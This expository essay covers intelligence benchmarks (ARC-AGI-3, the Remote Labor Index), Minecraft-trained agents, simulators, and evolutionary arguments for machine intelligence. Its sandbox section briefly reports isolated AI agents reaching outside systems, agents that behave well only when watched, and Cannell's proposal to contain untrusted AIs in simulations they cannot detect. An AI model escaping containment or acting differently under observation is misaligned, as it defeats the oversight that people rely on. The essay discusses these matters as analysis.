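In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by skill because a system with unlimited built-in knowledge or unlimited practice can become highly skilled at any number of tasks and still be unable to handle a new one. Deep Blue got its knowledge of chess from programmers, and AlphaZero got its own by playing an enormous number of games against itself. Since developers can produce skill in either way, skill alone is weak evidence of how a system will do at a game that nobody prepared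 it for.

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as "its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking account of what the system knows before it starts (priors), the practice it gets (experience), and how far the tasks differ from that practice (generalization difficulty). If two people who have never played Go reach the same standard, one after twenty games and the other after two thousand, they are equally skilled, but the first was more intelligent in Chollet's sense. The scope also has to be stated, and for general AI Chollet proposes the range of things people can do, with human beings as the comparison. This is as much a choice as the reference machine was, but it is made openly, and an experimenter can recruit people and test them.

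*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about such definitions, accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that everything people ordinarily call intelligence reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more practical worry that Chollet's tests, because they use a particular class of abstract puzzle, may measure aptitude for that class.

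In the first of them, ARC-AGI-1, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, which was supposed to make practice useless. But a company can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check its own solutions and train on the successful ones. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, believes that something like this happened to ARC-AGI-1 and its successor ARC-AGI-2, whether or not anyone intended it. The puzzle files use a number for each colour, and the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports as evidence that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think matched the numbers to the correct colours in its reasoning, although nobody had told it the code or named the test.

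### 135 games without instructions

The foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It replaces the grids with 135 small video games designed by hand. Anyone can play 25 of them. The foundation keeps the other 110 private, 55 for testing commercial models and 55 for its annual competition. These are harder than the public games and deliberately different from them.

A game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most five keys, an undo key and the ability to select a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. An AI model learns only this from its prompt: "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The designers assume players understand objects, simple geometry, basic physics and the idea that some things pursue goals. They left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", so that knowledge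 of human culture would not help. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

Ten members of the public tried each candidate game without training, and the ARC Prize Foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished. The human score of 100% in *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) therefore means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person can solve all of them.

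The score depends on the number of actions. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the AI takes $a$, the AI's score for that level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap on the bonus for beating the baseline. The baseline is roughly the median among people who completed the level. An AI that needs twice as many actions as they did gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15, so an AI that finishes the first three levels with twice the human number of actions, and then gets stuck, scores 6/15 × 25% = 10% for the game.

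Counting actions penalizes trial and error, the kind of experience Chollet wanted to control for. Computation between actions isn't counted, so a program can search billions of positions before it moves without penalty, provided it has already learned the rules and can simulate the game internally.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.10%. Two successors that spring also scored below 1%, GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Opus 4.7 at 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines why, using 160 recorded games. The models often identified what a key did but failed to fit that into a theory of the whole game. In one game, Opus 4.7 identified that one key turned a container and another dipped it in paint, but never worked out that it should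 turn the container and then dip it to copy the target picture.

The models also relied on bad analogies. They explained new games as Tetris, Frogger, Breakout or Pong because something on the screen looked similar, then used their actions to test rules that belonged to the other game. In Dedre Gentner's experiments, people also thought most readily of comparisons that were similar on the surface. The models' main weakness was evaluating the comparison afterwards. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions with a mistaken idea of what clicking did. It treated the win as confirmation and kept using the idea, which ruined its second level.

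### GPT-6 Astra under two test set-ups

Scores rose quickly over the summer. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.2% for that model later that month. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another, on the same private games.

The set-ups differ in what the model can remember. A language model plays through a program called a harness, which sends it each new screen and passes its chosen action back to the game. Before it answers, the model writes a long chain of reasoning that the user normally doesn't see. ARC Prize's Standard harness discards this reasoning after every action and keeps only the visible reply, so the model has to include notes in that reply on anything it will need later. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the hidden reasoning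 from one action to the next and condenses the older part when the record gets too long.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both harnesses at each setting for how much the model reasons.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
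| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Memory made more difference than reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with the adapter and no reasoning effort beat Astra with the Standard harness and maximum effort by 34 points. It also corrects a widespread comparison, repeated in TNW's own coverage, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, with which Astra scored 62.7%.

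OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that uniform conditions without any company's special settings keep the comparison between models fair. The Standard harness is better for ranking models from different companies, but the adapter seems more appropriate for comparing a model with people, because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier. ARC Prize now reports both results, though it maintains that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games using only its own notes.

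The adapter differs from a harness made for particular games because its memory features contain no strategy for the games. When a harness does contain strategy, much of the system's intelligence comes from the person who built it. Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around a few of the public games and then tried them on the rest. With one such harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another it scored 0% with or without the harness.

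With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games. Astra's notes show that it achieved this efficiency by inventing a compact, algebra-like notation for each game to record positions, rules and planned sequences of actions. In a further test, ARC Prize let it run its own code, and for a maze game with guards it wrote one program to find a route, then others for combat and for moving patrols. Astra's play is much better evidence of generality than Deep Blue's because Astra worked out the rules by playing and wrote the search itself, whereas programmers had supplied both in computer chess.

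Astra needed less experience than people did, but it cost far more. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the human testers received about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

Several later models have matched it. In ARC Prize's table of results to November 20, 2026, GPT-6.2 has 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra got its 100% with an adapter and scored 70.3% with the Standard harness, where Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%. Small systems have also improved. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes one that runs an open model on a single graphics processor without internet access. It tests guesses about a game in short bursts of actions and keeps files of confirmed and rejected rules. It scored 75.56 on the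 competition's public leaderboard. Frieder credits many separate design and training choices, so its score probably depends more on human preparation than Astra's does.

### The same models on freelance work

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is a very different kind of test. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. The score is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported scores of 41.3% for that model and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra. So GPT-6 Astra, which solves nearly every unfamiliar game with fewer actions than most people need, does about four in five freelance projects worse than a professional would.

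The two scores use different human baselines. ARC-AGI-3 compares AI systems with members of the public who came to a testing centre, while the Remote Labor Index compares them with people who do the work for a living. Most of the ARC testers would presumably fail most of the index's projects too. In Chollet's terms, the index measures skill and the games measure how efficiently a system acquires it, so a system could score low on the index and high on the games.

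But that does not explain the whole gap. Astra starts a project knowing far more than any ARC tester, and if its ability to learn a game carried over fully, it should be able to learn much of what it lacks as it works. The projects evidently require something beyond what the games require.

With an adapter, Astra scores slightly higher on the games than the 97.72% that ARC Prize's table lists for Fable 5.2, but Fable 5.2 does about twice as well on the freelance projects. With the Standard harness, Fable 5.2 also leads on the games, by 81.2% to 62.7%. Perhaps a long project requires something closer to good note-keeping than to a perfect memory of one's reasoning. Two models are far too few to establish this, but they do suggest that once scores approach 100%, game scores are a poor guide to which model is more useful.

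### What a closed game leaves out

ARC Prize does not call Astra a general intelligence. It notes that the games have "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals" and lack the complexity of the real world.

In a deterministic game, the same action in the same position always has the same effect, so one careful trial can establish a rule. Someone who wants to know whether an advertisement works needs many trials and some statistics. Nothing on the screen moves until the player acts, so there is no penalty for thinking longer. Players can also undo an action or restart a level after a mistake, whereas a freelancer who deletes a client's files or sends the wrong version to a printer may not be able to reverse the error.

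The greatest difference is probably the goal. Players of ARC-AGI-3 have to discover what counts as winning, which is an advance on chess, but a designer has already fixed the answer and the game signals when they have reached it. A client who commissions a logo may not know exactly what they want until they see a draft, and there is no signal that the logo is good enough. Other games, such as Minecraft, have no final level and let players set their own goals, but that also makes them hard to score.

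Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims about language models, expects this difference to matter. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he calls the model impressive and is pleased that it builds explicit symbolic models of the games, which he has long argued AI would need. He still predicts many problems with open-ended tasks and expects the model to perform best where a computer can check the answer. He also complains that outsiders know little about how Astra works. Without that knowledge, they cannot judge how much it practiced on similar games in training, which they would need to know to apply Chollet's definition.

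### Whether falling benchmarks track generality

Others think that success on each new set of games shows AI becoming more general. Results on earlier tests give this view some support. From 2019 to 2024, developers made language models far larger and most benchmark scores rose, but models that answered without first reasoning at length continued to do badly on ARC-AGI-1. Scores jumped with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reasoned first. ARC-AGI-2 scores then climbed during 2025, as coding agents became widely useful. *ARC-AGI-3* argues from this that the puzzles detected a new ability before its economic effects were obvious. Scores would not have followed this pattern if they had only tracked the size of models or the money spent on them.

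However, success on one test has been a poor predictor of success on the next. In ARC Prize's table, Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scores 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. What it learned about finding rules in still pictures helped it little in games it had to explore. This fits the objection that each test measures aptitude for its own class of puzzle. The foundation is preparing ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal describes as a test of inventing new ideas, for early 2027.

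The Remote Labor Index is better evidence for the optimistic view than the ARC series alone. Its best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, and the best ARC-AGI-3 score rose from under 1% to nearly 100% in the same period. Practice with coloured grids is unlikely to teach a model to do a client's project, so a shared improvement in exploring, remembering and planning could reasonably explain at least part of both gains. Companies could also have raised both scores by training for each kind of task separately.

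OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, when it scored 7.8% on games that untrained people can finish in minutes. The score was low partly because the test harness discarded the model's reasoning, which a long proof depends on. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize team now sees the same set of abilities in ARC-AGI-3 and in the year's AI proofs about the Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann hypothesis. If the team is right, the games measure abilities that matter well beyond games. But a formal proof is like a closed game in that a computer can confirm that it is finished and correct. Most freelance projects have no such check, and the best models still fall short of a professional on more than half of them.

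## Sandboxes as places to learn and as enclosures

People call Minecraft and other games without a final level "sandboxes", after the boxes of sand in which children dig and build as they please. In AI, a sandbox can mean a small world where a program plays and practises, or an enclosure meant to contain a program's effects. A child's sandbox is a bit of both, since children play in it and its border keeps the sand in.

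In software, a toy world and an enclosure can exist separately. A coding agent that repairs a company's real software on an isolated computer works in an enclosure, though the software isn't a toy. An agent that plays Minecraft on a public server is in a toy world, but real people read its messages. An agent practising in a sandbox can therefore still hurt people if the sandbox isn't also an enclosure. Concluding that it can't, because sandboxes keep mistakes inside, confuses the two meanings of the word.

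### From toy blocks to Minecraft

Around 1970 Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU, a program that moved toy blocks with a simulated robot arm and discussed them in English. *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (Winograd, 1973) explains why he needed a small world. If Sam and Bill want to take the girls to the movies but "they" have no money, readers know that "they" means Sam and Bill because whoever does the inviting usually pays, a fact that grammar doesn't supply. Winograd could not give a program everything people know, so he picked "a tiny bit of the world" and gave the program thorough knowledge of it.

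When the user asked for a big red block that had a green block on top of it, SHRDLU first found somewhere to put the green one. The user could define a "steeple" as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, then tell the program to build one, and it would first clear the other blocks out of the way. It could explain why it had moved a block by tracing the move back to a command. But it had no information about movies or money. Winograd acknowledged that people constantly work out what a speaker means, and that his program's rules covered "only the tiniest bit" of the knowledge this takes.

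Researchers hoped to make such microworlds more realistic and then join them together. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1988) argue in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* that this could never work. The worlds of business and theatre are elaborations of the everyday world, and they make sense only to someone who already shares ordinary human concerns. Nobody can therefore build the everyday world by combining small worlds that leave those concerns out.

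They were right about programs like SHRDLU, and Winograd himself lost faith in the approach. They also wrote that the problem of common sense had blocked all progress in theoretical AI for a decade. Language models have since largely got around that problem by learning from text about the whole everyday world at once, without anyone joining microworlds together. These models easily handle the example of Sam and Bill's money.

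Minecraft is still a toy world, but a far larger one. Each new game generates a different landscape of metre-sized blocks, with about 30 kinds of creature and more than 350 recipes for making things. He, Weilbach and colleagues (2025) chose it for *PLAICraft* partly because it has "neither explicit goals nor predefined storylines". They recorded people playing on a shared server and released 5,525 hours from 232 players. Nobody gave the players tasks. Some formed teams, and about ten of them built a communal base over the course of a year. Others stole things or exploited server bugs.

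Chess seemed further from general intelligence than open-world games because its fixed goal allows what Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, calls shortcuts, such as minimax search. A world with no set objective has no goal for a shortcut to reach, and a memorised route is useless when the landscape is new each time. *Games for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2023) accordingly calls open-world games an ideal platform for developing and evaluating artificial general intelligence.

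This advantage lasts only until someone sets a goal. In Minecraft many researchers chose the same one, which was to obtain a diamond.

### How Dreamer found diamonds

An experienced player needs about 20 minutes to get a diamond in Minecraft. The player collects wood, builds a crafting table and makes a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, then a stone pickaxe to mine iron, and finally an iron pickaxe that can break the diamond ore deep underground. Earlier systems had learned from recordings of people playing or from a series of easier tasks that researchers arranged. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes Dreamer, the first system to get a diamond without either kind of help.

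Dreamer has three neural networks that learn together. The first, the world model, compresses each screen image into a short code. Given Dreamer's next action, it predicts the code that will follow, the reward, and whether the game will continue. It improves by comparing these predictions with what happens. The second, the actor, chooses actions, and the third, the critic, estimates how much reward is still to come.

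Dreamer trains by starting from a recorded moment and having the actor play inside the world model for 16 steps, which is less than a second of game time. The critic estimates the rewards that would come after that. Training makes the actor more likely to repeat actions that turned out better than the critic's estimate. In the real game, Dreamer follows the actor and doesn't search ahead as a chess program does.

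All ten Dreamer agents found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, which took about nine days on a single graphics processor. Three other learning methods found none. But at the end of training, Dreamer got a diamond in only 0.4% of its games.

Dreamer had no human examples to copy, but it did have human help. The researchers gave it one point for each of 12 milestones on the way to the diamond, from the first log to the iron pickaxe and the diamond itself. Dreamer values later rewards less than earlier ones, multiplying a reward by 0.997 for every step it lies in the future. Minecraft runs at 20 steps a second, so a diamond 20 minutes away is 24,000 steps away. If the diamond were the only reward, its value at the start of the game would be

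$$0.997^{24{,}000} \approx 5 \times 10^{-32}$$

which is far too small to learn from. A log 30 seconds away has a value of about 0.16. The milestones turned an open world into a chain of short tasks, each close enough to the next for Dreamer to notice. Its success is good evidence that a program can learn a long task in constantly changing surroundings. It says much less about whether a program can find something to do when nobody has set a task.

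Dreamer was not built for Minecraft, and Danijar Hafner said in Scientific American's *This AI Speedrunner Taught Itself to Play Minecraft* that testing it on diamonds was an afterthought. With the same settings, the program also learned to play Atari games, navigate three-dimensional mazes and control simulated robots, more than 150 tasks in all. This range is better evidence of generality than the diamonds are, although Dreamer had to be trained separately for each task.

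### Practising in a generated world

The first Dreamer agents alternated between playing the game and practising in their model of it. Dreamer 4, presented in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), learned a model of Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing. It then practised only inside that model, and first played the real game when the researchers tested it.

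In 1,000 test games of an hour each, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time, made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time, and obtained a diamond 0.7% of the time. Although the diamond rate is higher than the earlier 0.4%, the conditions differed. Dreamer 4 had human recordings and twice as long per game, but it also had to use the mouse and keyboard as a person does, whereas the earlier agents could craft an item with a single command. People had divided the task into stages for both Dreamer 4 and the earlier agents. During the tests, the researchers prompted Dreamer 4 with one intermediate task after another.

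To test the accuracy of Dreamer 4's generated world, a person attempted 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The person completed 14, compared with 5 in the larger version of Oasis, an earlier generated Minecraft. In Oasis, large structures that nobody had built would soon appear after a player placed a few blocks. Dreamer 4's world avoids this problem, but its memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change on their own. An agent could hardly practise returning to a chest it left a minute ago, because the chest might no longer be there.

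Genie 3, another generated world from 2025, covers a much wider range of scenes because it was trained on varied real video as well as games. Hafner and his co-authors report that it offers only camera movements and one general "interact" button, and that such models still do not reliably reproduce the precise behaviour of objects. For now, developers must choose between a narrow world with fairly dependable rules and a broad one with vague rules.

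### A thousand agents in one world

In Project Sid, the company Altera put about 1,000 agents into Minecraft together. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital humans’ in a virtual world*, each agent combined ChatGPT with separate modules for functions such as memory and choosing actions, and with a top-level controller that received the most important information from the other modules. The researchers left the agents to themselves and checked on them occasionally. When Altera's founder, Robert Yang, showed the results to neuroscientists and AI researchers in 2024, some thought this might be a real route to general intelligence.

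They reasoned that a language model learns words only through other words, whereas an agent in Minecraft can ask for a pickaxe and receive one. The agents could also talk to each other about their shared world, and The Transmitter describes striking collective behaviour.

It is hard to tell how much of that behaviour arose in Minecraft. ChatGPT had already learned from human writing about how people trade, cooperate and quarrel, and surely also about how they play Minecraft. The experimenters could also prompt the agents with goals and ideas and use ChatGPT's ability to role-play. When such agents act like a society, they may be reproducing what they have read about societies. Dreamer started with no knowledge of the game, so it is better evidence about learning, though weaker evidence about society.

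### What a simulator leaves out

Any small world omits something, and training can make the omission worse by rewarding skills that depend on it. Suppose a robot hand is 10 centimetres to the right of a block and has to move directly above it. At each step a camera measures the distance $x$, and the hand moves back by some fraction $k$ of that distance. In the simulator the picture is always up to date:

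$$x_{t+1} = x_t - k\,x_t$$

The fastest choice is $k = 1$, which puts the hand over the block in one step, so training for speed will choose it. But suppose the real camera's picture arrives one step late. The hand then corrects for where it was, instead of where it is:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - k\,x_{t-1}$$

| Step | Simulator, k = 1 | Real robot, k = 1 | Real robot, k = ¼ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
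| 1 | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 0 | −10 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | −10 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 0 | 10 | 0.6 |

The skill that was perfect in simulation makes the real hand swing from side to side forever. A gentler correction would have worked, but it looked worse in the simulator because it was slower. More practice in the same simulator would not help. The developer has to add the delay to the simulator or, if its length is unknown, vary it at random during training so that only a skill that works across many delays does well. In 2019 OpenAI used this kind of random variation to train a robot hand entirely in simulation, and the real hand could then manipulate a Rubik's cube.

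Dreamer 4 also shows that skills can transfer. The agent practiced only in an imperfect model of Minecraft, yet this made it faster and more successful in the real game. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of games, compared with 11% for an agent built on Google's Gemma 3 that only imitated human players. In another experiment, the researchers gave the world model video of all three of Minecraft's realms, but keyboard and mouse records only for the ordinary landscape. The model still predicted the effects of actions in the other two realms, one full of lava and one of black towers, with 76% to 80% of the benefit it would have had from complete records. When the researchers also left out the video of those two realms, it did poorly.

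These transfers all stayed within Minecraft. He et al. write that the game's rich, open-ended dynamics make learned behaviour transferable to the real world, but they give this as a reason for choosing Minecraft, not as an experimental result. The claim may hold for planning several steps ahead, but it can't hold for Minecraft's physics, in which a block of stone stays in mid-air after a player digs away everything beneath it.

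### What the word suggests about an enclosure

An enclosure is supposed to protect the outside world, so it matters less how realistic the inside is. Calling it a sandbox suggests that the wall will hold, that someone outside is watching, and that mistakes inside do no harm.

The border of a real sandbox keeps in the sand but not the child, and whether a software enclosure holds also depends on what is inside it. SHRDLU needed no enclosure, because it could only move simulated blocks and type sentences. A long record of containing weaker programs is therefore poor evidence that an enclosure will contain stronger ones. A world's code may also permit things its designers never intended, as when players exploited bugs on the *PLAICraft* server. In August 2026, the evaluation group METR reported that supposedly isolated AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation had reached outside systems the month before.

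A parent can supervise one child fairly closely, but nobody can supervise 1,000 agents that way, and the Project Sid team checked on theirs only occasionally. Watching an agent also doesn't necessarily show why it acts as it does. If it knows it is being watched, it may behave well for that reason alone.

Mistakes often do no harm during training. When Dreamer dies in Minecraft, a new game starts, and nobody has to repair anything. Hafner and his co-authors want to train robots in generated worlds because a half-trained robot can be dangerous in the real one. But the trained agent is meant to be used elsewhere, and it takes its habits with it. Dreamer lost 0.01 points for each heart of health it lost and gained a whole point for each milestone, so a milestone was worth a hundred hearts. Death ended the game and the chance of further points, which gave the agent some reason for caution, but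 nobody would want a household robot to give injury so little weight.

Mistakes matter even inside the game when other people share it. The *PLAICraft* server has not reset its world in two years, so if one player destroys another's house, it stays destroyed.

### Cannell's simulated societies

Jake Cannell's *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022) combines both meanings of "sandbox". It proposes raising AI agents in simulated societies to find out which designs produce agents that care about others. (LOVE stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment".) A "simbox", short for simulation sandbox, would be an open-ended survival game in which agents learn to cooperate and compete. It would also be "a sandbox in the computer security sense", where developers can test a mind they don't yet trust. The simplest version would be a text adventure run by a language model, and a more advanced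 one would resemble Minecraft.

The agents would spend their lives in the simulation and never learn that it was one. Cannell would set it in a world with magic instead of technology, so that without computers they would lack the concept of a simulation. Human judges would watch from outside and score how the agents treated each other, but the agents would never see the scores and so could not learn to please the judges. In the final test, one agent would gain enormous power and could either sacrifice itself to bring all the others back to life or keep power permanently at their expense. Developers would then use the designs that did best to train a new agent in the real world.

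Cannell's reasons for testing in simulation are sensible. Engineers test cars in simulation, and a design that regularly produced tyrants in a simulated village would be a bad one to release. However, developers would learn more from a failure than from a success, because a design that behaves well in the simulation may not do so in the real world, which is very different.

*Blog post review* (2022), on the blog Bayesian Investor, calls Cannell's post "very interesting" and potentially important for making AI safe, but raises several doubts. Making the simulation realistic enough for a meaningful test could compromise the secrecy that keeps the agents inside. A small village might expose many kinds of psychopath, but testing how an agent would treat outsiders would take a larger society and far more computing power. An agent raised where resources are scarce might also seem modest only because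 it never had much to be ambitious about.

Cannell's own account of minds raises a further difficulty, since he holds that what an AI becomes depends above all on the world it learns from. If so, an agent raised among simulated wizards is weak evidence about an agent of the same design raised on human data. Cannell could reply that he is testing the mechanism by which an agent comes to care about others, and that people in very different societies also come to care about those around them. It is reasonable to hope that the mechanism would also work outside the simulation, but the simulation cannot confirm this, because the mechanism might depend on something in the simulated world.

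The greatest practical obstacle is that today's leading models learn about computers, simulations and safety tests from huge amounts of internet text before they act in any world. Cannell warned against putting such a system in a simbox. He thought a moderately superhuman AI with that knowledge could be hard to contain, and that its awareness of being in a simulation could spoil the test. His plan therefore needs agents that learn everything, including language, from scratch inside the simulation, and nobody has trained one to anything near human ability.

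He also doubts that everything that happens inside would be harmless. If the agents could suffer, their suffering would matter. He therefore suggests avoiding or faking pain where possible and storing the agents so that people could revive them later.

### Regulatory sandboxes

Lawyers borrowed the word "sandbox" for an arrangement in which a regulator lets companies test new products for a limited time under its supervision. Britain's financial regulator opened one in 2016, and companies have used it to test services on real customers. The European Union's AI Act also provides for regulatory sandboxes, where companies can develop and test AI systems before putting them on the market, sometimes under real-world conditions.

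The supervisor is the best-fitting part of the comparison, since a company has to agree a plan with the authority and follow its guidance. But the product need not have a wall around it, and mistakes can have real consequences. Under the AI Act, a company that keeps to the plan in good faith is protected from the Act's fines but remains liable for any damage it causes to other people. If a company says it tested its AI in a regulatory sandbox, the public learns that an authority supervised the test, but not whether the system was isolated or practised in a simulation first.

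## Evolution as evidence of how general intelligence arises

Minecraft and Cannell's simulated villages are small imitations of the only open-ended world that has certainly produced human-level intelligence. On Earth, natural selection produced it without a plan. Many people infer that engineers, who can plan, will be able to produce it too. In its simplest form the argument runs:

1. A blind process, natural selection, produced general intelligence.
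2. Engineers can do at least as well as a blind process.
3. Engineers can therefore build a machine with general intelligence.

The roboticist Hans Moravec was making a similar argument by 1976. He compared intelligence to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people built aircraft.

The argument is very strong if its conclusion is only that such a machine is possible. A human brain is a physical object, so at least one arrangement of matter has general intelligence, however unlikely it was to arise. But Moravec wanted to show that engineers could build the machine, and that conclusion depends on how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. If evolution succeeds on one planet in a trillion, an engineer who does no better than evolution will almost certainly fail. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, therefore add the missing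 premise that human intelligence was "non-hard" to evolve.

The second premise also needs its own support, because blind evolution produced the housefly and engineers cannot yet build one. Shulman and Bostrom point out that confidence in engineers has to come from something other than evolution, and that anyone with enough of that confidence doesn't need the evolutionary argument.

### What every observer finds

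Shulman and Bostrom argue that we can't conclude intelligence is fairly common just because it evolved on Earth, the one planet we know well, because that sample is biased. Only planets where intelligence evolved have observers, so every observer will find that it evolved on their own planet, however rare intelligence is.

Suppose the universe has $10^{30}$ suitable planets, and two hypotheses about how often intelligence evolves start out equally likely. Under the Easy hypothesis, it evolves on one suitable planet in ten, and under the Hard hypothesis, on one in $10^{20}$.

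| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Planets where intelligence evolves | $10^{29}$ | $10^{10}$ |
| Share of civilisations that find it evolved on their own planet | 100% | 100% |
| Probability under the self-sampling assumption | ½ | ½ |
| Probability under the self-indication assumption | almost 1 | about $10^{-19}$ |

Someone who ignored the selection effect would treat the Earth as a planet drawn at random. Such a planet has intelligent life with probability $10^{-1}$ on Easy and $10^{-20}$ on Hard, so finding intelligent life here would favour Easy by $10^{19}$ to 1.

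Under the self-sampling assumption, observers should reason as if they were randomly selected from some class of observers, such as all intelligent beings that evolved. On both hypotheses, every member of that class sees what we see, so the observation favors neither, and each keeps its probability of one half.

The self-indication assumption adds that your own existence favours hypotheses on which there are more observers. You multiply the probability of each hypothesis by the number of observers in your situation, then rescale so that the results add up to 1. If every civilisation has equally many such observers, this gives

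$$P(\text{Easy}) = \frac{\tfrac12 \times 10^{29}}{\tfrac12 \times 10^{29} + \tfrac12 \times 10^{10}} \approx 1 - 10^{-19}$$

These odds are the same as in the careless calculation. Even someone who initially thought Hard was a trillion times more likely than Easy would end up favouring Easy by ten million to one.

In a universe with only $10^{12}$ suitable planets, the chance of any civilisation arising would be about one in $10^8$ if Hard were true. The existence of even one would then be strong evidence for Easy under self-sampling as well.

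Philosophers have not settled which assumption is right, and both have odd consequences. Under self-indication, anyone who gives any probability above zero to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. Suppose, now, that God creates ten people in numbered rooms if a fair coin lands heads, and a thousand if it lands tails. Under self-sampling, a person who finds herself in room 7 should assign probability 100/101 to heads. By similar reasoning, being born fairly early in human history is evidence that humanity will end soon, which many people find hard to accept.

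### Octopuses, crows and locks

Under self-sampling, the selection effect does not bias some of the evidence from other lineages. Observers will always find that every step in their own line of descent took place, but nothing guarantees that the same abilities will appear on other branches.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. When similar abilities evolve separately, biologists call it convergent evolution. These cases count against the idea that getting from the first nervous systems to clever animals took extraordinary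 luck.

Human-level intelligence may still have depended on luck in other ways. As far as Shulman and Bostrom know, nervous systems evolved only once, and some obscure feature of the wormlike common ancestor may have made all later progress possible. Crow intelligence may also be like a chess program's skill, impressive but impossible to build up into anything more general. No other species has reached the human level, although humans may have prevented that by taking over the niche and driving the other hominids to extinction.

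The timing of evolution gives another clue. Imagine a burglar with one hour to open several locks by trial and error. If we hear only about burglars who succeeded, we learn little about how hard each lock was, because even a lock that normally takes a million years must have opened within the hour. The time left over tells us more. When there are $n$ hard locks, the chance of opening them all by time $t$ is roughly proportional to $t^n$, so among burglars who finish within the limit $T$, the share who finish by $t$ is

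$$\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^n$$

Human intelligence appeared about 80% of the way through the Earth's habitable lifetime. If evolving intelligence took seven hard steps, each unlikely to happen in the time available, 21% of the planets where it evolved would have produced it as early as ours did. If it took a hundred, the share would be about two in ten billion. Evolution therefore probably did not need hundreds of hard steps.

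A single improbable step could still make intelligence extremely rare, so Hard remains possible. But an engineer may not have to repeat that step. If it was in the chemistry of cells, for instance, a computer that runs on mains electricity avoids it completely. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that under self-sampling the record gives perhaps moderate support to the existence argument. Engineers now also have direct evidence, since they have built machines that work out unfamiliar games and prove open conjectures. Those machines don't show that intelligence evolves easily on other planets, but they make that question much less important for judging what engineers can do.

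### The evolution anchor

A more literal plan would be to rerun evolution on computers. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing power this would take by counting neurons, most of which belong to insects. They put the number alive at any time at about $10^{25}$. A very simple simulation needs about 1,000 operations a second for each neuron, and squeezing a billion years into one means running it a billion times faster than life:

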